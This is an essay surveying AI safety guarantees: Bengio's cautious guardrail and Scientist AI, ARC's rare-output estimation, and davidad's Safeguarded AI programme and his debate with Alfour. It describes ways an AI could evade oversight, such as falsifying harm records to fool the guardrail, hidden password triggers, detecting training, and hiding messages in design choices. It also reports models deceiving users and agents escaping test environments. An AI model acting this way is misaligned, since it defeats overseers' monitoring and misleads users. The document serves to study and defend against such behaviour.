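0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.021.

With a threshold of 0.05, the experiment would go ahead. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is 0.4, about 19 times the estimate. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong whenever that person is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate can't be lower than the right person's, so the guardrail uses that estimate, 0.4, and blocks the experiment.

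If the weights are good, an average is a better forecast than the highest estimate of how many unrelated actions will go wrong, but it isn't an upper limit on the risk of a particular action. A large set of theories will include one under which every action is deadly, so a guardrail that uses the highest estimate has to ignore theories that are too implausible. The paper's two main theorems are about where to set that cutoff.

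The simpler theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are distinct and can be listed, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest value of

P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action).

In the example these products are 0.00095 and 0.02, so the method picks the second theory and uses its estimate of 0.4. After enough data, the true theory is more probable than any other. Another theory can then have an equal or larger product only if it gives harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does, so the chosen estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an agent's observations usually depend on its own earlier actions, so they aren't independent.

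The other theorem drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the kept theories is never below the true risk, for any action at any time. If both theories in the example started at 0.5 and δ is 0.05, then α must be below 0.025. The second theory stays in, and 0.4 is a valid limit with 95% confidence. The proof uses a supermartingale, like the fault-level certificate: the true theory's probability may fall by bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

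The drawback is excessive caution. With a million equally likely theories and the same δ, α has to be below one in 20 million, so an action can be blocked because of a theory with hardly any support. Some simple theories may fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest having a human mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. Like an infra-Bayesian agent, their guardrail prepares for the worst member of a set, but it still requires a theory that is exactly true. They hope that later versions can use partial theories, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong.

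### An exploding slot machine

An experiment tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that the agent can see, each either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features raise the payout. Each of the 1,024 possible lists counts as a theory. The machine explodes if a payout goes above a certain level, so the agent's interest in large payouts conflicts with safety. The experiment consisted of 10,000 runs of up to 25 pulls each.

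For comparison, one guardrail was given the hidden list. It had almost no explosions when the threshold was low enough but many at a threshold of 0.1, as expected, since 25 pulls at a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail that used the average had no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds.

When α was close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. In between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than the average. For a 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely theories, α has to be below about 0.00005, which makes the guardrail extremely cautious. The experiment confirms that the bound works, but gives little reason to prefer the cautious guardrail to the average when the agent also has to be useful.

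### Attacks on the guardrail

The theorems are about exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for realistic theories. A working guardrail would use a neural network to estimate them, and would also have to search for the most cautious theory while the agent waits. An agent that tries many actions may find one that the network wrongly rates as safe, which would be another instance of Goodhart's law. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility and ask how to correct for the network's errors, but they don't have an answer yet.

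A capable agent might also interfere with the data. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If the agent falsifies a record, the new data favour the theory about records, and the guardrail starts learning to ignore concealed harm. The paper argues that, with a small enough α, both theories will probably still be in the set before any tampering. If the theory about real harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Blocking that attempt is very important because a successful one would weaken the theory that could have blocked the next.

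### Scientist AI

The guardrail also needs an estimator that has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called Scientist AI, that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched that June, develops the idea (LawZero, 2025). An overview from LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world, and proposes to increase only intelligence.

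LawZero's main publication of 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), gives a safety argument for the part of the system that makes predictions. The method changes the training process and converts most of the training data into records of who said what. "The bridge is safe" becomes "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the bridge really is safe. It can then learn from people's statements without adopting their beliefs or aims. The paper sets requirements for this conversion but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

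The training process must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours a predictor because of what its answers cause. Suppose several versions of a predictor forecast bank runs, and a forecast of a run can start one. If developers kept whichever version turned out most accurate after release, they might select one that causes runs. Consequence-invariant training compares the versions only on a fixed dataset. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but training does not reward it for those effects.

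A separate program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so going from 1% to 2% is about the same increase as going from one in a million to two in a million. A lenient threshold could therefore allow a large absolute increase in risk when the risk is already high.

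The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm too often even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. In an invented example, a catastrophe requires the predictor to understate the danger in 40 particular answers, and half of all predictors understate it in each one, independently. R is then 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most about one in a billion.

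But a single hidden goal could produce all 40 errors, in which case they wouldn't be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that this pattern of errors should be rare whatever its cause, and that consequence-invariant training does not select for it. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. The theorem assumes a limit on C, and nobody has measured C or R for a real network. An accurate predictor must model people who lie and scheme, so it contains much of what it would need to scheme itself. How often accurate predictors use those abilities for their own ends is an empirical question. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments to test them.

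The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the predictor can be safe by this definition and still approve a disastrous action. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger agents built around the predictor either.

Critics have long worried that a model's answers may not match what it believes, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. In the proposed design, the predictor can support an answer with statements in ordinary language and estimate the probability of each. A false reassurance would require a chain of false but mutually consistent estimates, and training penalises inconsistency. The designers accept that beliefs the system can't put into words could escape this check. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the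 narrower claim that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie when it expressed high confidence.

Another LawZero study is relevant to whether models can tell when they are in training. Researchers masked or added noise to the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use similar masking in training, the researchers suggest that a model might use it as a clue that it is being trained. A predictor that recognised training could behave differently afterwards, though the study didn't find any model doing this.

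*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues against using Scientist AI as a filter. According to its theorems, such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. Bengio and colleagues had acknowledged that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, and the critics ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One possible reason is that an agent can do things a pure predictor can't, such as carry out a long task, but the objection does weaken hopes for a guardrail that needs little compute. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies no filter can be perfect, a limit like the one on davidad's gatekeeper, but it doesn't show how often a filter will be wrong. Bengio's guardrail allows some errors but limits their probability.

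### The presumption of independence

ARC's method looks inside the network instead of judging its actions from outside. A heuristic argument is a calculation that treats things as independent unless there is a known reason to connect them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a program labels a model's output "catastrophic" only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

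10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

About three million samples are enough to estimate how often each of the three conditions occurs, whereas finding a single catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸. A proof that didn't assume the conditions were independent could show only that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million, since they might always occur together.

The estimate has to change if somebody finds a connection between the conditions. If the second condition holds in half of the cases where the first does, and the third is unrelated, the chance is 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is 500,000 times the original estimate. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument may stop being valid when people learn more. But it can rely on the assumption that small unexplained errors mostly cancel, which the proofs about small transformers could not do.

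ARC's researchers want an algorithm to calculate the estimate from an explanation of the network. They don't expect people to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. They also want every estimate to follow from a reason. Suppose the explanation so far suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Ordinary sampling would put the average near 1. ARC's algorithm would adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs until it had an explanation that applied to the rest.

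### Experiments on rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether looking inside a network helps estimate the chance of rare outputs. The tests used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each kind, Wu and Hilton generally chose 256 tokens that the model would rank first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method had roughly 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

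Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for the search. If the search makes an input 10,000 times more common than usual, each success with that input counts as 1/10,000 of a success. The other two methods used the model's internal activity. The more sophisticated one split the activity just before the output into two parts, then paired the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. It assumed the two parts were independent, which let it turn 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

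Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high costs about 1.4, and one ten times too low costs about 6.7. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the token's margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
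| Search that treats tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search that treats tokens together | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The search methods did best, but none of the estimates were precise. Always guessing about 11 times too high would give a loss of 1.48. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, because the two parts of the activity weren't independent.

Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more interested in methods that don't need to find an example. If a network computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But anyone who treats the output as random can estimate that output's probability at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A dangerous model might similarly respond to a trigger that no search would find.

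The search methods also looked better than they would in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real audit. Without that adjustment, the search methods often estimated zero for the rarest outputs. This is dangerous because an audit could report no risk only because it found no example. The recombination method avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high.

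Parulekar and Liu's new method estimates the chance of a rare event in stages. At each stage, it keeps the patterns of internal activity that come closest to producing the token and varies them. If a tenth of the patterns pass each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better than recombination on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The new method depends on a fitted model of the network's activity, and it badly underestimated some risks where that model was wrong.

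### Matching sampling

ARC has since turned to simpler networks, some of them with random weights, as Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Its researchers now work on a conjecture they call the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network should have a short explanation from which an algorithm can estimate its average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. With the time for N samples, the estimate should satisfy

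(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output)/N,

on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

On its own, this standard is too weak to be useful for rare catastrophes. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion and N is 65,000, the formula allows an error of about one in eight million, so an algorithm that always answered "zero" would pass. ARC hopes an algorithm that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit, but proving the conjecture would not guarantee this.

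In 2025 ARC reported algorithms that compete with sampling on several problems with random elements, including estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes and the chance that a random logical formula is true. In 2026 Wu and others extended the approach to wide networks with random weights. Parulekar and Liu report that it can beat sampling on such networks, including for some rare events. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* doubted that any results justified making heuristic arguments so central to an alignment plan. The newer results are real advances on the 2024 experiments and partly answer that doubt, but the networks were untrained, so the results don't show that the approach works on large trained models.

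Finding the explanations may be the harder problem. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of a fact about the world, and nothing in the network's structure explains why that fact is true. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a defender replied that the explanation could take such facts as given to the same extent that training does. Training already finds good networks without anyone specifying every trade-off, and a similar process might find good explanations. ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the network using about as much compute as the network itself, which would roughly double the compute needed for training.

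### Training against the estimate

ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training could lower the estimate by removing the dangerous behaviour, or by producing a model whose dangerous behaviour depends on a connection that the explanation leaves out. In the second case, the three conditions in the earlier example would come to occur together while the estimate stayed at 10⁻¹⁸. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate against an adversary, but the matching sampling principle covers only randomly chosen questions.

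The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it sees a password of 40 random characters from an alphabet of 64. On random text of that length, the chance of bad behavior is 1 in 64⁴⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷³. Even if that estimate is correct, the model is still dangerous, because anyone who knows the password can use it every time. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. Developers would then have to treat even a probability of 10⁻⁷³ as a warning, and define catastrophe so strictly that a harmless model could never cause one by accident.

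ARC also needs a program that recognises catastrophes. Its researchers suggest a team of language models that investigates each output, but they accept that a smarter model could fool it. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm could then be a poor estimate of how often catastrophes happen. To address this, they propose mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks good for the usual reasons or because something unusual has happened inside the model. This check also depends on an explanation of the model, so it isn't an independent safeguard if the explanation is incomplete.

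## Time, cost and international agreement

Davidad's plan could have failed even if every proof had been valid. The tools had to be ready before dangerous AI was, and safe use had to be valuable enough to justify its restrictions. Everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous had to follow the method or an equivalent one. Davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that he worked on this basis from 2022 to 2025. He still considers the plan technically feasible but no longer expects the world to adopt it in time.

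### The schedule

In 2022 davidad expected the Open Agency Architecture to take five to ten years. He recalls that many people thought this far too short. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, expected 30 to 60 years.

ARIA's first useful modelling tools are due by the end of 2027, at the early end of davidad's range, but people would then have to build and audit the world models. He said in the interview that AI capable of causing a catastrophe was at least a year away, so by his estimates it could arrive before the tools. He said the system would already need to be ready for the original strategy to work.

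Faster AI would also speed up the plan, but only part of it. Suppose proofs and programming took six years, and measurements, audits and negotiations took four. If AI did the proofs and programming ten times faster, the total would fall only from ten years to 4.6.

### The price of safe use

Under davidad's strictest rule, people would use a contained superintelligence only for problems with a single provably correct answer. He guessed in conversation that such tasks generate 5% to 12% of GDP, but he gave no list of the tasks, no method of counting them and no data from any industry.

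In an economy that produces £3 trillion a year, roughly the size of Britain's, these tasks would be worth £150 billion to £360 billion. That is the value of everything they produce, not the value that AI would add. If AI cut their cost by a third, the saving would be £50 billion to £120 billion, minus the cost of writing the specifications and auditing the world model. The gain could be larger if AI also solved problems that people can't solve at any price.

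The guess may be too low for the milder version of the plan. A grid controller needs a proof of safety, but it doesn't have to be the only safe controller. Accepting any design with a valid proof would let the plan be used in more of the economy, although the AI could then hide messages in its choice of design. The goal in Ammann's thesis is to find applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At £500 million each, it would take 100 of them to reach £50 billion.

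Either way, a company or country that accepted the restrictions would give up much of what AI could do for it. Its rivals would gain an advantage by refusing, so this loss also makes agreement harder.

### Why davidad gave up on a slowdown

The original plan needed nearly universal adoption. If ten developers could each build a dangerous AI, and each independently had a 90% chance of using the safe method, the chance that all ten would use it would be only about 35%.

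One of davidad's reasons for giving up is China's effort to make its own advanced chips. Manufacturers currently depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the best ones. Davidad cites a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese programme to end this dependence, and he compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. He argues that, whether or not the programme succeeds, it has already ruined the prospects for a slowdown, because China's leaders have good enough reason to believe it will succeed.

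He also thinks that governments and companies have become less afraid of their own AI since about 2024, because today's models seem fairly well aligned. They worry more that a rival will secretly break an agreement and overtake them. He says some would rather race than have everyone slow down.

An invented example shows how these reasons work together. Suppose a government values the future at 100 if both sides slow down, 110 if both race without catastrophe, and 0 if racing ends in catastrophe. If it thinks the risk from racing is 50%, racing is worth 55 and a slowdown is better. If the risk is 20%, racing is worth 88, so a slowdown is still better if the other side can be trusted. But if being secretly overtaken is worth only 50, a 24% chance of cheating reduces the value of a slowdown to 88 as well. If the risk from racing is 5%, racing is worth 104.5, and the government would rather race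 even if nobody cheated.

People who want a slowdown can accept the 5% figure and reject the conclusion, because the result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the government valued extinction at −1,000 instead of 0, racing at a 5% risk would be worth only 54.5. Davidad's own remarks give them some support. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a written conversation with Vals from January 2026, davidad called a risk of 5% to 8% unacceptable.

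Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects to help people coordinate on problems such as slowing AI, argued against racing that same month. In *Dialogue*, he and davidad debated whether AI models have learned what goodness is, and whether it is safe to keep making them more powerful. Alfour objected that developers are racing to build stronger systems when nobody would trust the existing ones not to lie to their users. If the world managed to slow AI for 20 years, he would use the time to build institutions that change a few things at a time and improve quickly. Davidad replied that freezing AI at its present level would probably go badly, because people can already misuse it for hacking, biological attacks and manipulation. He thought more capable AI now offered better odds.

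Davidad accepts that a big warning from an AI's own behaviour, rather than from human misuse, could make an agreement possible again, but he thinks such a warning is unlikely. His claim that a slowdown is infeasible therefore depends on what governments currently believe. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, which is a reason to think those beliefs could change.

Davidad is more hopeful about an agreement between the United States and China to limit misuse. Both countries would stop releasing their most advanced models for download and offer them only through services that block dangerous requests. Each side could keep racing. The agreement should also be easier to check than a slowdown, because public releases are visible, whereas a government can hide a data centre underground. But it wouldn't stop either country from building dangerous military AI, which he considers inevitable.

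### ARIA's changes of plan

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 with davidad as its director and a budget of £59 million. It was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The work had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In early 2025 ARIA, the agency funding the programme, offered £14.2 million to software developers for part of the toolkit (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). That April the University of Oxford (2025) announced that its researchers would lead two of the projects. One would use probabilistic models to give guarantees for AI systems that manage business processes.

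For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA's archived call shows that it first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then cancelled the £18 million grant.

Davidad explained why in an interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to colleagues shortly before the deadline, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

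ARIA moved the money to the toolkit and widened its purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware. It also plans to make the tools open source so that AI companies can train their models on them. Davidad argued that this could improve training because a proof checker, which requires correctness in every case, is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests.

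ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses such as electricity grids and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted the round to demonstrate a way of offering AI to customers that would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's programme page, this plan depended on developers not openly releasing AI with dangerous uses, but they did. The existing projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

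In spring 2026 davidad became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became its director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as routine. Directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and davidad had served almost three. He had announced his new approach to alignment on 1 April, but ARIA did not give his change of view as a reason for the handover.

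In a thesis that followed in May, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would focus instead on making society more resilient. Davidad had already proposed a formally verified firewall as an example. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control are exposed to attack because they now use the internet to send data that once travelled through dedicated wires. A verified firewall protects whoever installs it, even without agreement from other companies or countries, whereas the gatekeeper plan could fail if one developer refused to take part. But a firewall doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI or protect against a new virus.

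The agency invited cybersecurity proposals on 20 May. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article from ARIA's side, describes £20 million in funding for teams that work in eight-week sprints, so they can adjust their ambitions as AI improves. ARIA chose eight projects, which will receive £22 million, and a separate team will attack the systems they verify. A further call is open on a rolling basis. Innovate UK Business Connect gives the next deadline as 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each successful team. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027, though Ammann is considering another call for applications that year.

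### From containment to trust

At eight, davidad read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He changed his mind after DeepMind's Go programs succeeded. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them and became stronger. This suggested to him that an AI could become extremely capable without absorbing any human values, and he turned to containment and proof. According to the interview's introduction, in 2022 he put the risk of catastrophe above 70%.

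In 2025 he began to return to his original view. He had been questioning each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise, and for years he thought the answer was no. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be moving in the right direction. He now believes that there are moral truths, that capable models tend to discover them, and that models which have begun to do so will become better as they improve themselves. He has several reasons for expecting this:

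- Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to pursue goals. Davidad thinks it would be almost impossible to specify goodness for an AI that started from nothing, but that human writing contains enough information about it, mixed with a lot of rubbish, for an AI to find and refine.
- Good and bad behaviour seem to be linked inside the models. In experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. Davidad infers that training a model in one virtue should improve its character in general.
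- Customers dislike dishonest products. He calls OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar and blames too much reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for passing tests by any means. He thinks developers have learned to limit this kind of training because it makes their models worse to use.

Davidad expects some AIs to be dangerous and hopes that a coalition of good ones will contain them. He argues that if 20 AIs work together and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of turning against the group, a majority will never do so. If they turn independently, the daily chance of a hostile majority is less than one in 10²⁷. But if they share a flaw and all turn together, the chance is one in 1,000 per day, or about 31% over a year. He thinks that giving the AIs different instructions would probably make them independent enough, and that using models from different companies would help further.

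### The remaining 5%

Davidad now puts the total risk of catastrophe below 5%, made up of five dangers of roughly 1% each:

- He is wrong that AIs tend towards wisdom.
- Economic competition turns the land that people need for food and homes into solar farms.
- Someone uses AI to make an exceptionally deadly pathogen.
- A country attacks with military AI because it mistakenly thinks it has a decisive advantage.
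- Two powerful but violent coalitions go to war.

The first figure is remarkably low, given how uncertain the evidence is. If there were a 20% chance that davidad was wrong about wisdom, and a third of those cases ended in catastrophe, this danger alone would create an almost 7% chance of catastrophe.

The total also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Davidad is certain that biological humans will gradually lose their power to AIs, probably within a century, and he doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Anyone who accepts his forecast but considers a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe would have to put the risk close to 100%.

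### Evidence that nobody else can check

Davidad doesn't claim to have proved any of this. He told Alfour that existing benchmarks do a poor job of measuring the quality he has in mind and that question-and-answer tests don't measure it at all. He thinks someone who has spent more than 1,000 hours with language models can judge a new one in about two hours. The notes to his Cognitive Revolution interview quote him as calling his evidence so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence". He advises people to talk to the models and judge for themselves.

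Alfour objected that long conversations with an AI also change the person having them. People pick up associations, tastes and a sense of whose opinion matters from whatever they spend time with, and he thinks no amount of intelligence protects them from this. Davidad largely agreed, and said he would have avoided language models if he had cared only about keeping his own judgement sound. He wants some people to avoid them in case the models are misleading everyone else.

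Davidad and Alfour disagreed about how to respond to an AI's lies. Davidad recommended insisting on honesty and learning to notice increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour thought this was dangerous, because a person who objects to every lie they notice may end up with an AI whose lies they can't detect. Davidad answered that he still finds subtle deceptions every day and doesn't assume they have stopped.

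Even an unbiased judge would have trouble interpreting wise-sounding answers. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which wrote the introduction to the interview, pointed out that its agreement with davidad would be equally likely whether it had understood something true about goodness or merely reflected what people consider wise. Suppose someone gives the first explanation a 10% chance, and expects a wise answer 95% of the time if it is correct and 90% of the time if the second is. By Bayes' rule, a wise answer raises the probability of the first explanation from 10% to only about 10.5%. A thousand more conversations would add little if they all tested the same ability.

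Alfour also denied that anyone has found a single underlying concept of goodness. If people or machines had found one, he would expect progress like that in calculus, with an agreed definition and reliable methods for whole classes of problems. But people still disagree about abortion and can't say how best to bring up children. Davidad replied that mathematicians could find the areas of simple shapes centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that the rule of law and concern for animals were comparable early successes. He predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would disappear by 2032. His critics can at least check that prediction, although people may not agree on whether it has come true.

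Current models' behaviour poses a problem for Davidad's view. Alfour said that Claude Opus often deceived him, in conversation and in programming work. Davidad accepted that models often try to deceive their users, and blamed reinforcement learning and badly written instructions from developers. He may be right, but an explanation that attributes good behaviour to the model's real character and bad behaviour to interference can fit almost any evidence. It would be more convincing if he predicted how much each kind of training would increase lying, and someone then measured it.

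Readers of the debate raised other objections. One argued that a model may know what goodness is without caring about it, and that several well-meaning models can still do harm together, especially when dealing with strangers' agents that may be trying to cheat them. Another suspected that models repeat the moral views of the culture that dominates their training or the language of the conversation. As evidence, this reader said that some versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave the Russian position on the war in Ukraine when answering in Russian.

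### Whether the formal work still matters

Davidad has changed his mind much more about whether his original plan is needed than about its technical claims. He hasn't said that world models are impossible or that the proofs would fail. In the debate with Alfour, he said that he was still working on formal verification tools and that nobody should use today's models in critical systems without them. His change of view doesn't affect the objections from people who doubt that anyone can model biology or human behaviour.

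He now expects AIs to be the main users of the tools. Good AIs would use them to build reliable software and to prove things to one another as they form their coalition. But a proof that a program is secure can't show that its author is good, because a hostile AI can also write a secure program and prove it correct. The coalition would need another way to recognise its members.

One technical weakness of the plan is its reliance on AI assistants to help write the world model and the specification. If he is right that models are becoming honest, those assistants are less likely to mislead the people they work for. Ammann treats this as an open question. She writes in her thesis that the programme's benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and that her team will keep reviewing whether to assume that they remain reasonably steerable until 2030.
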